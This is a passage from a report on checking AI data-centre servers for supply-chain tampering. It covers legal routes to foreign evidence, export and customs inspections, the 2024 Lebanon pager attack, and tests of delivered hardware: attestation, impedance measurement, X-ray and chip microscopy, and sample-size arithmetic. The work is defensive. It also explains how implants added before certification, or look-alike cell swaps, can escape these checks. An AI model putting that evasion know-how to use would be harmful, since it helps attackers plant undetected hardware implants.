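| China | **Uncertain:** narrow, customer-style visits look defensible, but broad or government-linked audits are risky | **Uncertain:** ordinary test results probably, supply-chain maps probably not | **Settled:** manufacturing data is exempt from export formalities if it contains no personal or important data. **Uncertain:** what counts as important |
| Taiwan | **Settled:** yes, if the manufacturer agrees. **Practice:** its customers can often block a visit | **Settled:** yes, if the owners of any secrets agree. **Practice:** some will allow reading but not copying | **Settled:** usually yes. **Uncertain:** records that touch on core chip technologies |
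| Mexico | **Settled:** yes, if the plant agrees. **Practice:** the foreign parent usually decides | **Settled:** production records yes, but personal data usually needs the worker's consent | **Settled:** no general ban. **Practice:** the main database may already be abroad |
| United States | **Settled:** yes, if the plant agrees | **Settled:** yes, if the owners of any secrets agree. **Practice:** a Taiwanese parent may have to release them | **Settled:** yes for most records. **Uncertain:** detailed technical data under export controls |

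## Evidence that governments and courts can compel

A private assessor can't force a factory, its parent company or its customers to hand over evidence. Prosecutors and courts can, but their powers mostly apply only within their own country. To get evidence from Taiwan, Mexico or China, they need another government's help or a company in their own country that they can order to produce it. The times in this table are rough estimates, and no law guarantees them.

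| Route | Who can start it | Time | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal legal assistance | A prosecutor | Months, often most of a year | Records, testimony, searches, seized hardware |
| Hague Evidence Convention | A party to a lawsuit, through a judge | Six months to more than a year | Specific documents, answers from witnesses |
| Letter from one court to another | A party to a lawsuit, through a judge | A year or more | Whatever the foreign court agrees to collect |
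| Order to a company in the United States | A prosecutor, some agencies, a party to a lawsuit | Weeks, or many months if the company resists | Records the company controls, including some stored abroad |

### Requests between prosecutors

The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so each side's unofficial representative office signed their agreement on criminal evidence. Under the American Institute in Taiwan's *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2002), the US Attorney General sends a request to Taiwan's Minister of Justice, naming the investigating authority and the suspected offence. Taiwan can then use its own legal powers to compel people to testify or hand over records, and to search a factory if the request would justify a search under Taiwanese law.

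The agreement would suit a tampering case quite well. The American side can name people to attend the questioning and ask questions, so a hardware specialist could ask a repair technician about a particular board. Anyone who has held a seized item can be asked to certify its custody and condition, which would help if the board were later used as evidence in court.

Taiwan may refuse a request that would harm its security or similar essential interests, but refusals seem to be uncommon. Taiwan's justice minister said the two sides had made 160 requests by April 2013 and received the help they wanted in 146, according to UNPO's *Taiwan* (2013). These figures don't cover speed, and the agreement only requires Taiwan to act promptly. In 2013, a US presidential review group estimated that requests from foreign governments to the United States took about ten months on average.

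Some of the best evidence would be lost during a ten-month wait. The server in the earlier example was finished on 1 September 2026. If prosecutors request its records on 1 December and receive an answer in October 2027, the factory will probably have deleted the video, door logs and inspection images by then, though it should still have the repair history. In an emergency, Taiwan can accept a request in another form, such as a phone call, with written confirmation within ten days. A prosecutor should use that call to ask Taiwan to secure the video.

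The United States has had similar agreements with Mexico since 1991 and with China since 2001. American prosecutors have complained in court that China seldom answers requests in full, and a request to find out whether Chinese officials altered a circuit board would be among the least likely to succeed.

A private assessor cannot use any of these agreements directly, and the Taiwanese one expressly gives private persons no right to obtain evidence. The assessor's role is to give investigators a reason to open a case. An unexplained component on a board might be enough, but a three-hour gap in a shipping log almost certainly would not.

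### Lawsuits and letters between courts

A developer that sues a supplier can ask an American judge to seek evidence abroad. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, the judge sends a letter of request to a central authority in the other country. The Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official records, lists China and Mexico in its Treaty Database as parties with reservations. Taiwan is not a party.

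The reservations concern Article 23, which lets a country refuse requests for pre-trial discovery, the American practice of searching an opponent's files before trial. Letters Blogatory's *New Hague Conference Table on the Hague Evidence Convention* (2011) calls the article the "bête noire" of American lawyers. China and Mexico have each refused only in part. China will provide documents that are clearly listed in the letter of request and have a direct and close connection with the case. Mexico requires that the lawsuit has begun and that the letter identifies the documents and explains why the recipient probably has them.

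An assessor's earlier work could therefore determine whether a request for evidence succeeds. A request for "all repair records" would probably fail in both countries, while a request for the repair history of one board, identified by its serial number and build date, might succeed. China also doesn't let American lawyers question witnesses on its territory for a U.S. case.

To get evidence from Taiwan for a private lawsuit, an American court has to send a letter rogatory, a request that the foreign court grants as a courtesy. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice lists a statute on such requests on its *Law and Agreements (or Arrangements)* page. The US State Department warns that letters rogatory can take a year or more. So evidence in Taiwan, the most important of the three places for server records, is relatively accessible to an American prosecutor but slow to obtain for an American company with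 a lawsuit.

### Orders to an American subsidiary

Ordering a company in the United States to produce the records is often faster than requesting them through the Hague Evidence Convention. American courts can demand documents in a company's "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them, and the Supreme Court decided in 1987 that litigants don't have to try the Convention first.

The usual dispute is over whether a company controls the records. A parent normally controls its subsidiary's records, but a subsidiary less often controls its parent's, and the big ODMs' American plants are subsidiaries. Some courts ask whether the subsidiary has a legal right to the records, and others ask whether it can get them in practice. If technicians at Wistron's Fort Worth plant look up board histories in the Taiwanese database every day, a court using the second test would probably order the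 plant to produce them. Records that the Texas staff never look up, for boards Wistron made in Taiwan, would be harder to get.

Foreign secrecy laws do not always excuse a company from handing over records. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks that had refused to give records to American investigators. The banks had argued that Chinese law forbade it. An ODM with a billion-dollar plant in Texas has a lot to lose from such fines, but a board maker in Huizhou with no American business could ignore the order.

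### What official visitors look for

US officials already visit foreign companies to check on exported goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment (*Annual Report to Congress*). The bureau had only 11 export control officers in foreign regions in 2025, according to a bill in Congress reproduced by congress.wiki. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks, so each would have averaged nearly 150 a year, often across several countries. The bureau planned a significant increase in overseas enforcement for 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025).

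An officer on one of these visits confirms that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended, but doesn't look for tampering. The allegedly staged inspection in the Supermicro case suggests that even this confirmation can be wrong. The check covers goods exported from the United States, so the officer usually visits whoever received a server, not whoever built it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about one in every 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Officers never carried out 23 of the checks, and staff left another 76 open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Managers learned of this only from the auditors. At the bureau's request, the public version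 of the audit omits the kinds of goods that went unchecked, so an assessor can't tell whether they included servers.

The number of checks in China rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 the next year. In October 2022 the bureau had announced that it would restrict exports to companies whose governments kept blocking checks. China also lifted its pandemic travel rules that winter, so the threat may explain only part of the increase.

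Customs officials make a different kind of visit under CTPAT, the voluntary programme whose seal rules apply to many trucks from Juárez. They review the security of members and of companies in members' supply chains. Foreign manufacturers can join only if they are in Canada or Mexico, so a plant in Juárez is eligible but one in Taoyuan isn't. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 157 staff for almost 11,000 members. Staff did more than 2,400 reviews in 2024, some by video link, according to CT Strategies' *CTPAT 2024 Impact Report*.

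CTPAT reviewers check fences, badges, staff screening and seals, which make it harder for someone to reach a crate, but they don't open servers. Most of the incidents that customs records for members are drug seizures. The others include trademark violations, smuggled people and unsafe products, and there is no category for altered electronics. GAO found that 39% of the incident records it examined didn't describe what officers had seized. For an assessor, the most useful rule is probably that members must do their own investigation of any security incident as soon as they learn of it. A CTPAT member plant in Juárez should therefore have files on past break-ins, which an assessor can ask to read.

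### The pagers of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, exploded in an Israeli attack, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. More than 40 people died and more than 3,000 were wounded, according to DW's *Exploding pagers in Lebanon not made in Taiwan* (2024). Several governments then investigated the supply chain with powers that no private assessor has. They also knew that someone had altered the devices, which an assessor of servers will rarely know.

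The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Its chairman said that a Budapest company, BAC Consulting, had made them under licence. Taiwanese prosecutors opened a case on 18 September and searched offices the next day, taking account books, contracts and export papers (Focus Taiwan's *Prosecutors search Gold Apollo, BAC offices over Hezbollah pager explosions* (2024)). The people they questioned agreed to searches of four sites (Taipei Times 2024).

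Hungary reached a conclusion even faster. On 18 September, the day its security services began investigating, a government spokesman announced that the devices had never been in the country. The services later said the same, according to Telex's *Pager blasts* (2024). Telex also linked BAC to Norta Global, a company in Sofia. BNR's *A SANS investigation rejects "Bulgarian connection" with the detonated pagers in Lebanon* (2024) reports that by 20 September, Bulgaria's security agency, working with customs, tax and interior officials, had ruled out any import, export or manufacture of the devices there. The prime minister said that only money had passed through Bulgaria, on invoices for services, according to BTA's *PM Glavchev* (2024).

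The Hungarian investigators learned most from payments. BAC's director gave them contracts and invoices, according to Telex's *Hungarian-Italian woman implicated in pager blasts turned contracts and invoices over* (2024). Norta sent BAC more than €1 million between March 2023 and June 2024, and BAC sent Gold Apollo more than €717,000. Customs files showed only two BAC imports in 2022, one of them a single sample pager valued at $10. A Taiwanese firm, Apollo Systems, apparently sent the sample in October 2022, but Focus Taiwan reported that the firm was not registered until April 2024. Perhaps an earlier business used the same name, or one of the records is wrong.

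From these papers, the pagers seemed most likely to have gone from Taiwan through Hong Kong to Lebanon, but the director didn't know where they were made. Taiwanese prosecutors closed their case on 11 November, eight weeks after the attack and a day after the Israeli prime minister's office acknowledged the operation (Chiang, 2024, *Taiwanese companies and people were not involved in exploding Lebanon pagers*). They concluded that a company called Frontier Group Entity had made the pagers outside Taiwan and had traded and shipped them. Gold Apollo had licensed its trademark to Frontier in 2022 and had never made that model itself, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan court rejects damages claim over Lebanon pager blasts* (2026).

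Public accounts still don't identify the factory or the people behind Frontier. L'Orient Today's *Norway drops investigation into suspected links to Lebanon exploding pagers* reported that Norway's security police also looked into Norwegian links and found no grounds to continue. Each country mainly wanted to know whether its own companies or territory were involved, and had little reason to trace the rest of the chain once it was satisfied that they weren't. Thirteen people abroad later sued Gold Apollo in Taiwan, but in January 2026 the court dismissed the case without considering the evidence because they hadn't authenticated their lawyers' authority in time.

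A server buyer is in a better position than Hezbollah was, because an attacker could hardly pass off an unknown company as Foxconn. But an attacker could pass one off as an established maker of transceivers or power controllers, and the real brand owner might have licensed its name to that company. An assessor should therefore ask the brand owner of each important part whether it licenses its name to other companies, and which factories those companies use.

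### How the United States got to inspect Chinese auditors

Investigators usually arrive after the harm is done. Regular inspections could find problems earlier, and the United States has gotten an unwilling China to accept them at least once, for financial audits.

American law requires the auditors of companies listed in the United States to submit to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, wherever the auditors are. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities did not allow these inspections. The board said in 2021 that they had insisted on a cooperative agreement, then took positions that prevented the two sides from completing one or fully carrying it out. In 2020, Congress passed a law to ban trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row, and in December 2022 it cut the period to two.

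In August 2022 the two sides agreed that the inspectors could choose any firm and any audit, and could pass what they learned to the securities regulator. Thirty inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining work by affiliates of KPMG and PwC, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. In December the board withdrew its finding that China was blocking access. It said this was possible only because of the leverage the law had created (Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*).

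The inspectors reviewed eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven, including all four of KPMG's. By November 2023 the board had fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million (PCAOB's *All International Updates*). It was still publishing reports in January 2026, when it released one on KPMG in Hong Kong (PCAOB (2026)). But the next month the head of the securities regulator said new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland (2026), *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

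China also kept some companies out of inspectors' reach. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A server manufacturer could likewise move its most sensitive work to a plant that inspectors had no right to visit.

### Whether the same threat could open server plants

In Taiwan and Mexico, manufacturers rather than governments keep assessors out, so Washington would have to threaten the manufacturers. They depend heavily on American buyers, who also depend on them. The United States could do without a few hundred Chinese stock listings, but it couldn't easily stop buying servers from Taiwan and Mexico, its two main suppliers, so nobody at Foxconn would believe a threat to ban all those servers.

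A smaller threat might work. The government could require inspections only for servers that hold the most sensitive models, and give manufacturers two years to comply. An ODM that refused would lose those orders to a rival, and American developers would still get their servers. The large cloud companies could set similar terms in their purchase contracts without waiting for Congress.

The threat of lost sales would probably fail in China. The dispute over financial audit papers put hundreds of companies' American listings at risk, whereas server inspections would matter to a much smaller group of part makers. Evidence of whether Chinese spies have altered a circuit board is also more sensitive than audit papers. Beijing could respond with the trade bans in Order 834, and I expect it would accept the lost sales rather than let American inspectors into a board plant.

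Inspections on the audit board's scale would also take a lot of staff time. Thirty people for nine weeks is about 1,350 working days for eight audits, nearly twice the 700 days a year estimated earlier for two-day visits to all 350 Vera Rubin plants. The audit inspectors were also mostly looking for poor work in files that accountants are required to keep, whereas an attacker who hides an implant leaves no such file.

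### What reaches a private assessor

Most of what governments collect never reaches an assessor. American grand juries, which issue many of the subpoenas in criminal cases, work in secret. Taiwan can also ask the United States to keep evidence confidential or use it only in the case it was requested for. Evidence usually becomes available when prosecutors put it in an indictment or present it at trial, perhaps years later. Under the American Institute in Taiwan agreement, anyone may use evidence for any purpose once it has properly become public.

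An assessor can get some of this evidence more quickly by asking the developer or the ODM for copies of what it handed over in response to a grand jury subpoena. A company that receives such a subpoena can usually talk about it, unless a court has ordered otherwise, and it normally keeps copies. It can no longer say that the records would be too hard to find, though it may still refuse on its lawyers' advice.

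An assessor could also see much more by working for the prosecutors as a technical expert, but probably couldn't use any of it in a report to the developer's customers.

### What intelligence agencies know

Other states' intelligence agencies are the organisations most likely to know about tampering by a state. They may have a source inside the attacking service or intercept its messages, and some have altered hardware in transit themselves. Such an agency could know which batch of boards to inspect, information that no factory log would contain.

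An intelligence agency that knew of tampering would often have reasons to keep quiet. A warning can expose the agency's source. If the attackers don't know they have been discovered, the agency can watch what they steal and perhaps feed them false information. It may also want to use the same weakness against someone else. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell manufacturers about newly discovered security flaws, but that process may not cover an implant that a rival has planted. American agencies have a duty to warn people who face killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but the duty doesn't extend to stolen model weights.

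An agency has stronger reasons to speak when the target is a leading American AI developer and the thief is a rival state. In that case, I think the agency would probably tell the developer something, at least once it had found a way to protect the source. It might be less forthcoming if the attacker was an ally or the developer was foreign.

A government agency's warning about tampering would most likely go to a few company employees with security clearances. They couldn't repeat it to an assessor who lacks a clearance, and perhaps not to their own purchasing department. A cleared assessor could hear it only if the agency agreed, and couldn't publish it. Asking the employees to sign a statement that they know of no tampering doesn't solve this. Their lawyers would probably tell them never to sign one, even if it were true, because a later refusal could reveal that they had received a warning.

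Public reassurance from a government is hard to interpret too. After Bloomberg's 2018 report on Supermicro boards, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre each said it had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. These statements are some evidence against the story, since officials who knew it was true could have declined to comment. But neither agency said it had examined the boards, and another part of government could have known more.

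An agency can sometimes give useful advice without revealing the secret behind it, such as telling a developer to replace a certain model of network card. The developer can pass that advice to an assessor if the agency allows it. The assessor should then ask the developer to keep the old cards, since a laboratory may be able to find out what was wrong with them.

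## Testing delivered servers when the factory is closed

An assessor who gets nothing from the factory or a government can still examine the delivered machines. The owner has to agree, because most tests take a server out of service and opening one may void its warranty. A developer that rents its servers needs the cloud company's permission even to remove a cover.

The table lists the tests from cheapest to most destructive. The times are rough estimates for one tray or board from an NVL72-type rack, assuming the assessor already has the equipment and something to compare the results with.

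| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Time per unit | Does the unit survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging, seals and serial numbers | Swapped units, careless opening | Anything done before packing, skilled resealing | 10–20 minutes | Yes |
| Firmware hashes and attestation | Changed firmware, swapped parts that identify themselves | Silent parts, changes made before the factory issued the certificate | A few minutes | Yes |
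| Photographs | Added, missing or different parts on the surface | Changes inside a board or chip | 1–3 hours | Yes |
| Electrical measurement | Extra or replaced parts connected to the power supply | Small changes inside large chips | 1–4 hours | Yes |
| X-ray images and CT scans | Parts hidden under chips or inside the board, altered wiring | Changes to a chip's logic | An hour to several days | Usually |
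| Chip removal and microscopy | Changed circuits inside a chip | Circuits that look alike, changes to the design file | Weeks to years | No |

### Labels and firmware

Staff first compare the serial numbers on the crate, tray and boards with the shipping papers and with the numbers the machine reports once it is on. A mismatch usually has an ordinary explanation, such as an unrecorded warranty replacement. The check would detect a swapped tray, but not a part added to the original tray.

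The easiest way to check firmware is to ask each component for a hash of it, but a BMC running altered firmware could report the correct hash. An engineer can instead read the BMC's memory chip directly, which takes perhaps an hour per board. Wood (2018), in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, thinks such an audit would be easy. However, a hidden part between the memory chip and the BMC could change the code as it loads, leaving the stored copy correct. Wood says NCC Group has built tools that do this.

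### What attestation can prove

Attestation makes a false answer harder to give. The assessor's computer sends the device a random number. The device returns it along with hashes of its firmware, all signed with a secret key that should never leave the device. The assessor checks the signature against the device's certificate, checks that the manufacturer signed the certificate, and compares the hashes with those the firmware's owner published. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.

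*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a NIST project that tried this kind of check on servers from Dell, HPE and Intel, a set of Seagate drives, and several laptops. Each computer's maker recorded its components in a signed certificate. When the machine arrived, software compared the certificate with the components it could detect. The team gave Intel's software the component file of a different machine, and then the wrong certificate, and it rejected both. In another test, the team changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring system detected the change.

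These tests show that the software can spot a mismatch. Nobody in the project tried to hide an implant from it, so the tests provide no detection rate. Diamond and colleagues say that the work was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, and that it covered only protections a customer can verify electronically.

The project's equipment list includes no GPU servers. An AI rack has far more parts that would each need a certificate, and data centres replace parts constantly. The NIST team handled replacements with "delta" certificates, in which the machine's owner usually records an authorised change. In a cluster of thousands of boards, anyone who could issue delta certificates could also approve an altered part.

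The more basic limit is that a valid certificate is much better evidence against tampering in transit than against tampering during assembly, because the evidence begins at the factory. On the Dell server, the factory lists the components after assembly, the BMC creates a key, and Dell's manufacturing certificate authority signs the certificate. If someone added an implant before then, the certificate describes the altered machine as genuine. The later check also relies on data from the BMC, which is a particularly attractive target for an attacker. *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft internet standard, describes a device's certificate as the manufacturer's statement of its provenance as it left the factory.

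An accelerator chip contains its own key and the circuits that hash the firmware and sign the result. If someone altered those circuits at the chip plant, the accelerator could sign the correct hash for firmware it wasn't running. The signature would be valid and the chip would be on Nvidia's list. Someone who copied keys during installation could also imitate genuine devices. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection of AI hardware against physical attacks by states as a problem that still needs research.

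Attestation is still the most useful of these tests for the effort involved. It takes minutes and needs no tools, so an operator can run it on every accelerator instead of just a sample, as the SL5 draft recommends. It rules out the easier attacks, so an attacker must either tamper very early or use a part that never identifies itself.

### Photographs and electrical measurements

A part that doesn't identify itself may still be visible. The assessor photographs both sides of a board under fixed lighting, and software overlays the photographs on those of another board or on the factory's inspection images. In a liquid-cooled tray, metal plates cover the accelerators and much of the board around them, so photographing the whole board requires disconnecting the cooling and refitting it afterwards.

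Wood says someone who adds an implant to an existing board has to attach it with wires that a trained inspector can see. But if the attacker changed the board's design before manufacture, hardly anyone without the original design data could detect the change. A substitute chip in an identical package would also look like the original.

Electrical tests can detect some changes that a camera can't. Almost every component on a board connects to the board's power supply, so adding one slightly changes the board's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. For *PDNPulse* (2022), Zhu, Shan and colleagues made ten copies of the Arduino Due, a small hobbyist computer board, and added three hidden circuits to each of five. With the boards switched off, they touched probes to five points on one power supply and measured the impedance over a wide range of frequencies. The measurements distinguished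 all five altered boards from the five genuine ones.

The experiment tested only five altered boards, all with the same changes. Detecting all five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 45%. The Arduino has two layers and just over 50 components, and the most complex boards that Zhu and colleagues describe have six layers and hundreds of components. An AI server board can have 20 or more layers and probably thousands of components on dozens of separate power supplies, each of which needs its own measurements. The method also does not cover changes inside chips. Its main attraction is price, since the team's custom probe costs about $20, although the analyser it plugs into costs far more.

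A blind test by the US Air Force Research Laboratory was much less encouraging. The NIST report *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022) describes the test. The laboratory designed an encryption circuit and five variants, had a chip plant make them, and tested whether five pre-commercial measurement systems could tell them apart. It had designed the variants to be detectable by the effects these systems measured, but none of the systems detected the differences at a statistically significant level. The test involved chips, not boards, and the equipment may have improved since, but an assessor should give it more weight than results from a method's own inventors.

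A more recent method needs no examples of tampering. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model only on the normal power use of microcontrollers, so that it could flag unusual measurements. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and microcontrollers are much simpler processors than accelerators. They propose using the method between basic functional tests and expensive forensic work, which seems about right.

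Electrical tests can miss larger changes in larger chips. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives a rule of thumb that these tests typically detect only changes at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. A Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors, so even at the more sensitive end of that range, a change of up to about 20 million transistors could go unnoticed.

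*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes measuring impedance from inside the chip, where altered logic affects the result more. This could eventually suit accelerators, which combine several dies in one package. But the sensor is part of the chip, and *Two Countermeasures* warns that someone at the plant can alter any built-in detection circuit so that it never raises an alarm.

Another approach uses radio waves. A transmitter inside a metal case produces a pattern of reflections that changes if anything inside moves. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) cites an earlier demonstration in a running 19-inch server, which is closer to a real rack than most of these experiments. Zhu and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for detecting supply-chain attacks because they need the metal case. These methods could perhaps detect tampering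 during shipping if the factory took the first measurement, though a cable that shifted in transit might cause a false alarm.

### X-rays

X-ray images can show missing or misaligned parts, and copper traces that someone has joined, cut or thickened, according to *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023). A flat image combines all of a board's layers, so a 20-layer board is hard to read. Computed tomography (CT) takes images from many angles and reconstructs each layer separately.

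Inspection after delivery famously exposed tampering at the US embassy in Moscow. Booth and colleagues recount that in the early 1980s Soviet agents intercepted electric typewriters on their way to the embassy and added devices that logged and transmitted keystrokes. American technicians found the devices in 1984, after shipping the embassy's equipment home and X-raying it. But an added circuit is much harder to spot among thousands of legitimate parts on a server board than in a typewriter.

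CT scanning a server board is slow. *Deep learning based workflow for accelerated industrial X-ray Computed Tomography* (2023) gives a typical time of 30 to 60 minutes for small 3D-printed metal parts and reports that machine learning can cut this by up to 70%. A large server board needs many overlapping scans at a resolution fine enough to show its wiring, so a reasonable guess is several hours to a few days per board. Somebody then has to interpret the images, and *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) calls reverse engineering boards from CT scans a manual process that relies heavily on experts.

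Laboratories can also use X-rays to image a chip's internal wiring. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), a new detector recorded the data for a small circuit in just over 10 hours, which had previously taken 210 hours. Less than two hours of data gave almost the same resolution. If the method keeps improving at that rate, it could become useful to assessors within a few years, but nobody has scanned a whole accelerator this way.

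Booth and colleagues note that the established inspection standards cover chips, not circuit boards or assembled systems. They also quote the chip industry's trade association, which complains that laboratories reportedly using these standards have misjudged whether chips were authentic. An assessor who hires such a laboratory to examine a server board should first give it a few boards with harmless, known changes and see how many of the changes it finds.

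### Looking inside the chips

To check a chip's logic, a laboratory grinds and etches away the silicon from the back, photographs the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the design file. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on chips from four manufacturing generations. Each generation is named after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means finer circuits.

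All About Circuits explains that one group couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead. The genuine chips then differed from their files in 40 places, and a second group had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. The chips contained 3.4 million cells, the small standard blocks from which designers build logic. The table gives Puschner and colleagues' results.

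| Generation | Area imaged | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found every added cell. It missed three changes, all of them cells in the 28 nm design that the other group had swapped for different ones.

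Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a better method and found all 40 changes. They also found that some cells with opposite functions, including five pairs in the 28 nm cell library, look identical in these images, so better software can't tell them apart. When they swapped two such cells in the 28 nm design of a small processor, the processor treated every program in simulation as if it had full privileges. They didn't manufacture the chip, and more elaborate microscopy might separate some of the pairs, but the result shows that a dangerous change can be far too small for an electrical test to detect and invisible to this kind of imaging. A chip designer can avoid using the look-alike cells, but an assessor of a finished chip can do little about them.

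These chips are also far smaller than an accelerator. The two dies in a Blackwell accelerator cover about 1,600 mm² in total. At the 28 nm imaging speed, one microscope would need about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, to image them, and Blackwell's much finer circuits would take longer. A laboratory could instead image just the most sensitive area, such as the circuits that check firmware. If those circuits covered 5 mm², the imaging would take about eight days, but Nvidia would have to say where they are and provide the design file.

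The examined chip can't go back into service, so the result applies to other chips only by inference. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) raises a similar objection to sending a chip away for a test it survives, because many strangers handle the chip before it returns. It proposes inspecting the chip in place with infrared light, which passes through silicon. Infrared can't resolve individual transistors in a modern chip, but it could reveal an extra die or a large added block if the assessor can remove the cooling plate and the back of the chip is bare.

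Wood advises companies against a detailed forensic examination unless a server is behaving strangely, because it would probably be inconclusive and too expensive. This is sensible advice for most companies, but a developer that claims to withstand attacks by the most capable states has a better reason to take a few boards apart, since a thoroughly examined board can serve as the reference for cheaper tests.

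### Choosing something to compare with

Most of these tests compare the delivered unit with a reference unit that the assessor trusts to be unaltered. Researchers call a trusted chip a "golden chip". If the reference came from the same altered batch or design, the two units will match and the test will miss the alteration.

Booth and colleagues distinguish between checking that a part is what the manufacturer intended and checking that it matches the rest of its batch. The batch check is far easier because it needs nothing from the manufacturer, but it detects only parts that differ from the others.

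| Reference | One altered unit | A whole altered batch | An altered master design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another unit from the same batch | Yes | No | No |
| A unit from another plant or an earlier batch | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| The designer's current files | Yes | Yes | No |
| A copy of the files from before the change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the comparison could reveal the change if the test itself is sensitive enough.

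A good assessor would use several references. Two boards from the delivery, one board from another plant, and one that an unrelated customer bought a year earlier would cover the first two columns fairly well. But manufacturers change suppliers and revise designs, so units from different plants and years have many innocent differences. Zhu and colleagues say that a trusted reference has to allow for approved substitute parts. Each allowance gives an attacker a little more room to hide a change.

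Some researchers are trying to detect tampering without a trusted reference for comparison. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) calls comparison with trusted chips unrealistic in modern supply chains. Its method looks for statistical anomalies in a chip's electromagnetic emissions and focuses on hidden circuits that wait for a trigger. It presumably works only if such a circuit does something unusual during the measurement, which a patient attacker would try to avoid. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) examines whether circuit boards can be verified without a reference. An assessor could use such methods to choose boards for closer inspection, but a clean result would be weak evidence that a board is unaltered.

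### How many boards to inspect

Suppose a delivery contains 10,000 boards, enough for about 280 NVL72 racks, and the assessor inspects a random selection with a perfect test. How many inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered board?

The chance of finding no altered boards is easier to calculate. If 100 of the 10,000 boards are altered, the first one inspected is clean with probability 9,900/10,000, the second is then clean with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. The assessor multiplies these fractions until the product falls below 5%, which happens at the 294th board.

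A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. If the assessor inspects *n* boards, each altered board has a chance of 1 − *n*/10,000 of escaping inspection. The chance that all *K* altered boards escape is therefore about (1 − *n*/10,000)^*K*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

*n* ≈ 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/*K*))

For *K* = 10, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so *n* is about 2,589. The exact answer is 2,588. If only one board is altered, the assessor has to inspect 95% of the boards, or 9,500.

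Real tests miss some altered boards. If a test catches 80% of those it examines, each altered board's chance of escaping detection rises to 1 − 0.8*n*/10,000, and the required sample size rises by about a quarter.

| Altered boards in 10,000 | Inspections with a perfect test | Inspections with a test that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 294 | About 370 |
| 10 | 2,588 | About 3,240 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% is out of reach |

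In the last case, testing all 10,000 boards would give only an 80% chance of detection. Repeating the test helps if it misses boards at random, for instance because of measurement noise, but not if it can't detect a particular kind of implant at all.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, testing 3,240 boards would also produce about 32 false alarms, and the assessor would have to resolve each with a slower test.

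Only quick, inexpensive tests are practical on this scale. If a CT scan takes four hours, one machine running nonstop would need 14 months to scan 2,588 boards. A board in a rack that costs nearly $4 million is worth roughly $100,000, so destructive testing of 294 boards would cost about $29 million in hardware alone. A realistic plan would run attestation on all 10,000 boards, photograph several hundred, X-ray a few dozen and take apart perhaps three, chosen partly for oddities in the earlier results.

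### When the attacker wants one machine

An attacker who knows which rack will hold the weights may need to alter only one board. A sample of 294 boards then has a 2.9% chance of including it. A sample of 30, which is closer to what most buyers would pay for, has a 0.3% chance. A clean result from a small sample is therefore decent evidence against widespread tampering but almost no evidence against a targeted attack.

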